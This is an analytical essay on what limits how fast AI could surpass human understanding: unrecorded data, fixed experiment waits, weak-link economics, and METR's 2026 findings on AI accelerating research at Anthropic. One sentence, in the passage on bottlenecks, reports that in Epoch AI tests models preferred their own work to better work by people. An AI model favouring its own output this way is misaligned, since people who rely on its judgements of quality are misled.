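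Davidson grants that such deals could fail. Some owners would rather run their business than sell it, or would hold out for more money. Firms may not trust an AI company to keep a model exclusive to them. Employees may resist training their replacements, and the law may delay some uses of customers' data, though he doubts that this would be a large obstacle. Some skills belong to a single person, so an AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice to learn them, and hiring more people wouldn't speed this up.

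Davidson expects competition to overcome most refusals, since a firm that uses AI could undercut one that doesn't. Whether a firm gains by holding out depends on how replaceable its data are. If any one of five bakeries could teach an AI to bake, each has a reason to sell before the others do. If the AI needs the records of all five, any of them can block the deal by demanding too much. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, but his argument gives no time limit for industries with little competition.

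Reed also doubts that AI researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms is better without a great variety of real problems to test them on. He thinks evolution produced human learning by exposing our ancestors to a similar variety. Davidson proposes digital tests, including World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. These might not reveal problems with tasks that depend on other people's changing reactions, because a game's designers have already fixed most of its responses.

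Davidson and Reed disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both think AI would need data from the wider economy. Davidson's plan relies on hundreds of thousands of workers and on deals with firms in every industry, and a footnote in Reed's essay mentions hiring workers to wear cameras. They disagree mainly about how much data AI would need and whether collecting it would take months or much longer. AI companies are also far less isolated than the data centre Reed imagines, because they already have customers. Patel expects that once models can learn on the job, combining the experience of all the copies at work could itself cause an explosion of progress. If he is right, the need for practice would favour AI over people, who can't merge what they have learned.

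### What no archive could contain

Much of the knowledge an AI lacks already exists and is missing only because nobody has recorded it or agreed to share it, but some of it does not exist yet.

| What the AI lacks | Example | What would supply it | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of ordinary work | How a nurse calms a frightened patient | Cameras and willing hospitals | Access |
| One person's skill | A polisher's tricks at Zeiss | Time beside that person | Access |
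| Scattered facts | Which ships will sail half empty | Messages, or prices | Access |
| Preferences not yet formed | Whether people will like a new kind of music | Playing it to them | Intrinsic |
| Reactions to the AI's own acts | How drivers respond to its traffic forecasts | Publishing the forecasts | Intrinsic |

An experiment by Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) showed how preferences can form through exchange. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs. The rest belonged to one of eight separate groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rankings otherwise differed between groups. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another. The groups had the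 same songs and listeners were assigned at random, so nobody could have predicted that song's rank in a group from the music or from the average listener's taste.

This supports Reed's claim that some market data don't exist until the market produces them, but he overstates it, because quality still predicted part of the outcome. GPT-4's success with unpublished social science experiments also shows that a model can sometimes predict how people will react to something new. An AI could start with a good guess about what customers want, then learn the rest by selling to them.

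Reactions to a forecast create a different problem. Suppose a website predicts how many people will visit a beach, and some stay at home when it predicts a crowd. If it predicts *f* visitors, 1,000 − 0.5*f* come. A prediction of 500 brings 750 people. If the website then predicts 750, only 625 come. Juan Perdomo and colleagues called this *Performative Prediction* in a 2020 paper, meaning that a prediction changes what it predicts. They write $D(\theta)$ for the data that arise when people respond to a model with settings $\theta$, and call a model stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces:

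$$\theta_S=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on an outcome *z*. For the beach, the stable prediction is 667, because 667 people then come.

The website will reach this number by using the latest attendance as its next prediction, since each error is half the size of the last. If people respond more strongly, so that 1,000 − 1.5*f* come, the stable prediction is 400, but the same method never reaches it. Starting from 500, the next predictions are 250, 625, 63 and 906, and the errors keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining settles down if people's response is weak enough.

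A forecast can therefore sometimes come true even when publishing it changes the outcome. The economist Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that if votes change gradually with a published election forecast, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. To find that forecast, the forecaster must know how voters respond. Attendance figures from before the website existed can't show whether the number in the formula is 0.5 or 1.5. If the response follows a straight line, two published predictions are enough to find out, so an intrinsic limit doesn't always cause much delay.

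Recordings of people's work have the same weakness. Jobs may change in response to AI, a point Reed credits to Herbie Bradley. A thousand accountants could record their work this year, but once AI does the routine parts, their clients may ask for different things. The recordings would then show a job that no longer exists, and the AI would have to learn the new one by doing it.

People face these limits too. An AI could run more trials at once than any person could, but the trials need human participants. If ten million AI agents each tested an idea on 1,000 customers a month, that would be ten billion trials, more than one for every person alive.

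## How these difficulties affect the speed at which AI could surpass human understanding

Forecasts of very rapid progress usually start with AI research, which requires little contact with customers and no experiments on living cells. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do all of that research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, who would then improve the software further. If each improvement took less time than the last, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Diminishing returns would work against this, since researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

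A simple model shows which force wins. Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles *r* times whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles, and AI does research at a rate proportional to that efficiency. To double the efficiency once more, the total research has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, but the work now goes twice as fast as it did one doubling earlier. Each doubling therefore takes

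$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Eth and Davidson compared past efficiency gains with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that *r* is probably above 1. One such gain came between 2012 and 2017, when researchers cut the computing needed to run an image-recognition program at a given level of performance by a factor of 18. However, much of the progress in language models may have come from better data, and AI may not be able to keep improving its data at the same rate.

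### Longer steps and fixed waits

In his Forethought article, Davidson argues that developers have improved their data mainly by bringing them closer to the best work people can produce. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the bankers, it has nobody to copy and must use scarce computing time to make better examples itself. Davidson thinks it can do this, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

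AI would also have to master techniques that nobody has written about. Today's models know the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum posts and programs, not just from the paper that introduced it. If an AI invents a replacement, none of that material will exist. It might use existing techniques as well as people do but do worse with its own inventions. It could write the missing tutorials, but models often learn less from text written by AI than from text written by people.

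Davidson argues that these difficulties would slow an explosion without stopping its acceleration. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next 8, the next 5.3, and so on, each two-thirds of the last. This corresponds to an *r* of about 2.4. However many steps there are, the total never exceeds

$$12+8+5.3+\dots=\frac{12}{1-\frac23}=36\ \text{months}.$$

If the data difficulties make every step 50% longer, the steps take 18 months, 12 months, 8 months and so on. Each step still takes two-thirds as long as the one before it, so the total approaches 54 months.

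If each step also needs an experiment that always takes six months, the first three steps take 18, 14 and 11.3 months, and no step can take less than six. The total after *n* steps is $36\left(1-(2/3)^n\right)+6n$ months, which grows without limit.

| Steps completed | Months with no difficulty | Months if every step is half as long again | Months if every step includes a six-month experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
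| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| 5 | 31 | 47 | 61 |
| 10 | 35 | 53 | 95 |
| 20 | 36 | 54 | 156 |

The two kinds of delay look almost the same at first. They differ by two months after two steps and by eight and a half years after twenty, so a fast start would be weak evidence of how long the acceleration could last.

Davidson's conclusion depends on the handicap slowing each step by the same proportion. If the handicap grew by half at every step, it would cancel the acceleration, and every step would take 18 months. He argues that it should not grow, because every new technique arrives without tutorials, so the tenth should be no harder to master than the first. In the more detailed part of the article, he describes the slowdown as happening only once, since an AI that has learned to master a new technique from a few papers no longer needs tutorials. The delay would then be even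 smaller. He would be surprised if data difficulties more than doubled the length of an explosion, though he thinks they might considerably delay its start, because there are few records of how good researchers choose what to work on.

AI research has few delays that can't be shortened. Training a new model can take months, but Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten that too. Davidson is more worried about a shortage of computing power for experiments. Some improvements show their full value only in larger models, so progress might be half as fast with a fixed stock of chips. That would halve *r*. In the example above, each step would then take eight-ninths as long as the last instead of two-thirds. Even if the first step still took 12 months, the total would rise from three years to nine. If *r* started at 1.8, halving it would end the acceleration. Davidson accepts that this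 shortage could prevent an explosion, though he classes it as a limit on computing rather than data.

Learning about the rest of the world involves many more fixed waits. A six-month drug trial takes six months no matter who designs it, and researchers studying how children turn out have to wait for them to grow up. A business testing a new product has to wait for customers to use it. Needing many examples causes a proportional delay if AI can generate them or reuse old ones, but a fixed wait if each example has to show a long-term result, as with the forester's trees.

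Computational hardness and chaos can slow AI's progress because each equal gain may require several times as many resources as the one before. If the data don't contain the answer, working faster won't help until someone makes a different kind of observation.

A fixed wait delays the next step only if that step needs the result. An AI company can train its next model without knowing whether a new drug works, so AI research could speed up for years while medicine advanced much more slowly. AI would then surpass people first in subjects that give results quickly. Medicine could still move much faster than it does now. If steps that take people five years took six months instead, progress would be ten times as fast, even if it got no faster after that.

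### If no mind can be much cleverer than the best people

Learning might be so hard that no single AI could far exceed the best human minds. Even if no AI could surpass John von Neumann, many copies could together outdo human researchers, because a company could run as many as its chips allowed. A million copies thinking at ten times human speed would do ten million years of thinking in a year, while the world has roughly nine million full-time researchers, few of them as brilliant as von Neumann. Each copy would also do a year's thinking in about five weeks, so the copies could outdo people even at problems that only one mind can work on at a time.

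The argument is strong for subjects like mathematics, where most of the work is thinking and a proof checker can reject mistakes. It is weaker where copies have to rely on their own judgement, because they are likely to share one another's errors. If one copy's estimates have a typical error of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of *n* copies has a typical error of

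$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

The average estimate of a million AI copies is a thousand times as accurate as one copy's if their errors are independent, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of copies improves accuracy by a factor of at most about 1.4. Human experts share assumptions too, but they have different teachers and experience. A company could vary its copies to reduce the correlation, though it couldn't give them experience that nobody has recorded.

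Running more copies of an AI also adds less and less to the search for good ideas. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of a million is nearly five standard deviations above the average, and the best of a billion is only about six. Someone still has to recognise the best idea. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were doing more of the work at every stage of research but still rarely did the high-level planning.

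Running many copies of an AI helps least when results take time to appear. Ten million von Neumanns could plan a better clinical trial and run trials for a hundred diseases at once, but they would still have to treat each patient for six months to learn the six-month result. They also could not escape the limits that chaos puts on forecasts. Even if each AI's ability stopped near the human level, the copies would leave people far behind in subjects that depend mainly on thought, but in slower subjects their main advantage would be breadth. They might soon know more than all human doctors combined without finding out any sooner whether a particular drug is safe for ten years.

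### The case for slower change

Arjun Ramani, a journalist, and Zhengdong Wang, an AI researcher, assembled the arguments against a sudden transformation in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023). They note that trend growth in income per person in the richest economies has never exceeded 3 per cent a year, despite electricity, computers and the internet. Their main explanation comes from the economist William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that the sectors that improve least can hold back the whole economy. Suppose people want both essays and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't help with construction, the economy may only double in size, because people still need buildings and those take as long to build as before.

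Ramani and Wang apply the same reasoning to research. If each new paper requires someone to read the earlier ones and someone to pipette fluids into test tubes, then someone must still pipette after the reading is automated. They quote the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project in which nobody may leave until everyone has finished. In his view, automating only part of it gives no acceleration. As in the six-month experiment, automation brings a one-time gain, and then the remaining task limits the speed of research. But AI may eventually do that task too, and each task it takes over brings another gain.

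The essay adds two groups of obstacles. Much knowledge is tacit and unrecorded, as Reed also argues, and societies often decline to use technology they already have. London could have automated some or all of its Underground drivers' work decades ago, yet it still pays them nearly twice the national median wage. Ramani and Wang also say that regulation and complicated physical work hold back housing, energy, transport and health care, which together make up more than a third of the American economy.

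Some of their technical evidence is now out of date. They quoted a 2023 judgement that attempts to build AI drivers had "comprehensively failed", but Waymo now provides more than half a million driverless rides a week. They also reported a warning that using ten times more computing for training was impractical. These errors don't affect the point about essays and buildings, which holds however good AI becomes at writing.

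*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes that point more exact with a model of "weak links," tasks that limit total output because other tasks can't easily replace them. Jones and Tonetti find that machines' productivity at the tasks they do has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises output by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. They estimate that it accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), but caution that their numbers are preliminary.

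How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\eta$, a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If task *i* accounts for a share $w_i$ of the total and people or machines now do $x_i$ times as much of it, a standard formula says that output grows by a factor of

$$\left(\sum_i w_i\,x_i^{(\eta-1)/\eta}\right)^{\eta/(\eta-1)}.$$

When $\eta$ is below 1, even an unlimited amount of one task raises the total only to $(1-w)^{-\eta/(1-\eta)}$ times its old level, where *w* is that task's share. For example, *w* might be 2 per cent for software in an economy and 40 per cent for thinking in a research project.

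| $\eta$ | Growth from unlimited software | Growth from unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.67 times |
| 0.9 | 1.20 times | 99 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

When $\eta$ is 0.5, unlimited thinking brings the same gain as it did for the ten-year drug project, where no amount of thought could replace a trial. When $\eta$ is 0.9, good thinking can replace most experiments, and the gain is about sixty times larger. In his reply to Kelly, Amodei in effect argues that $\eta$ is higher in biology than it looks. An estimate of $\eta$ for the whole economy can't settle this, because it mostly reflects goods and services such as housing and haircuts.

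The model's forecasts vary widely with its assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites figures from the paper in which AI makes output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor still considers this too slow and expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

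Other economists identify different bottlenecks. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), some essential physical tasks remain too expensive to automate even with unlimited computing, so people keep doing them. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the bottleneck is the cost of having people check AI's work. This fits the Epoch AI tests, in which models preferred their own work to better work by people, but human checking would stop being a bottleneck if AI could judge work reliably.

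These models concern output, which is a poor measure of understanding. AI could know more about cancer than any doctor for years before this showed up in economic growth, since people would still have to build clinics. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward. Building something requires every link in the chain to work, but an attacker needs to break only one, for example by hacking a virology laboratory.

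### Is AI progress already speeding up?

In November 2026 two companies' internal data gave the best evidence so far on whether AI is accelerating AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

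The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause. Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster.

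A doubling is more than many people expected. *My picture of the present in AI*, published before METR's results, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since engineering is one part of the work. In informal polls, Anthropic staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because a speed-up for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

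METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but it has little confidence in that finding. It also acknowledges that the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and so may exaggerate the improvement. The report is therefore good evidence of acceleration where feedback is quick and clear. It bears on biology or economics only indirectly, because faster research might produce a better learning algorithm. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

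OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change in overall speed. Its agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour research tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent between March and October. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports the company's caveat that some of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. It also reports that OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the whole field since late 2024. OpenAI staff attributed nearly all the main ideas behind the company's latest models to people.

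AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because developers began training models to reason step by step. A new method like this can cause a burst of progress that isn't self-reinforcing, and it is hard to tell such a burst from the start of an intelligence explosion with only a year of data.

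OpenAI's tasks also come from a workplace where a failed program produces an error message within minutes. Success on them is weak evidence of how well AI would treat a frightened patient or manage a field of wheat. It is more relevant to self-driving laboratories, where writing code and monitoring equipment take up much of the time between experiments.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in response to METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this by November below 4 per cent. They now all expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone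 than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Several of their methods extend recent trends and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure. It gives a later date if they also assume that the speed-up was 1.2 in May, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 by November is slower than the growth in most of the cases that match the 1.7 figure.

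The group's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. At the end of 2025 it forecast superintelligence in 2034, after finding that progress was slower than in its scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved the date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters were right to revise their forecasts as evidence came in, but changes this large suggest that any single date is very uncertain. The latest forecast also relies heavily on a report whose key evidence is not public.

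The forecast for AI researchers concerns work that AI can mostly do inside a computer, so waits that can't be shortened should have little effect on it. The forecast about top experts covers much more. An AI could meet that standard by planning experiments and interpreting the results better than any biologist, while still knowing no more than biologists do about how a new drug affects people after ten years. It would surpass human experts in skill before it had discovered much that they didn't know. How long those discoveries would take depends on which difficulties it faced.

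### What would relieve each difficulty

In the table, "more copies" means more AI minds working at once, and "more money" means more chips, robots, laboratories or paid volunteers. The last column compares an AI with people who have the same data and tools.

| Difficulty | Faster thinking | More copies | More money | Better instruments | Does it bind humans equally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data don't contain the answer | No | No | Yes, if it buys new kinds of observation | Often | Yes |
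| Learning takes too many examples | Partly, by finding better algorithms | Yes, if they can gather and share examples | Yes | Partly, by making each example more informative | No, people currently need far fewer |
| Finding the rule takes too much computation | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly | Sometimes, by allowing revealing experiments | Yes, and people reach the limit sooner |
| Experiments are slow | Only the planning and analysis | Only where experiments can run side by side | Only where experiments can run side by side | Yes, if they reveal an early and reliable sign of the result | Yes |
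| Chaos limits forecasts | No, though it helps with control | No | Slightly, through more measurements | Slightly, and perhaps not at all beyond some point | Yes |
| Skills and local facts are unrecorded | Partly, through better guesses | Yes, if people let them watch or practise | Yes | Yes, through cameras and sensors | No, the people who do the work already have them |
| Preferences and reactions don't exist yet | No | Partly, until they run out of people to ask | Partly | No | Yes |
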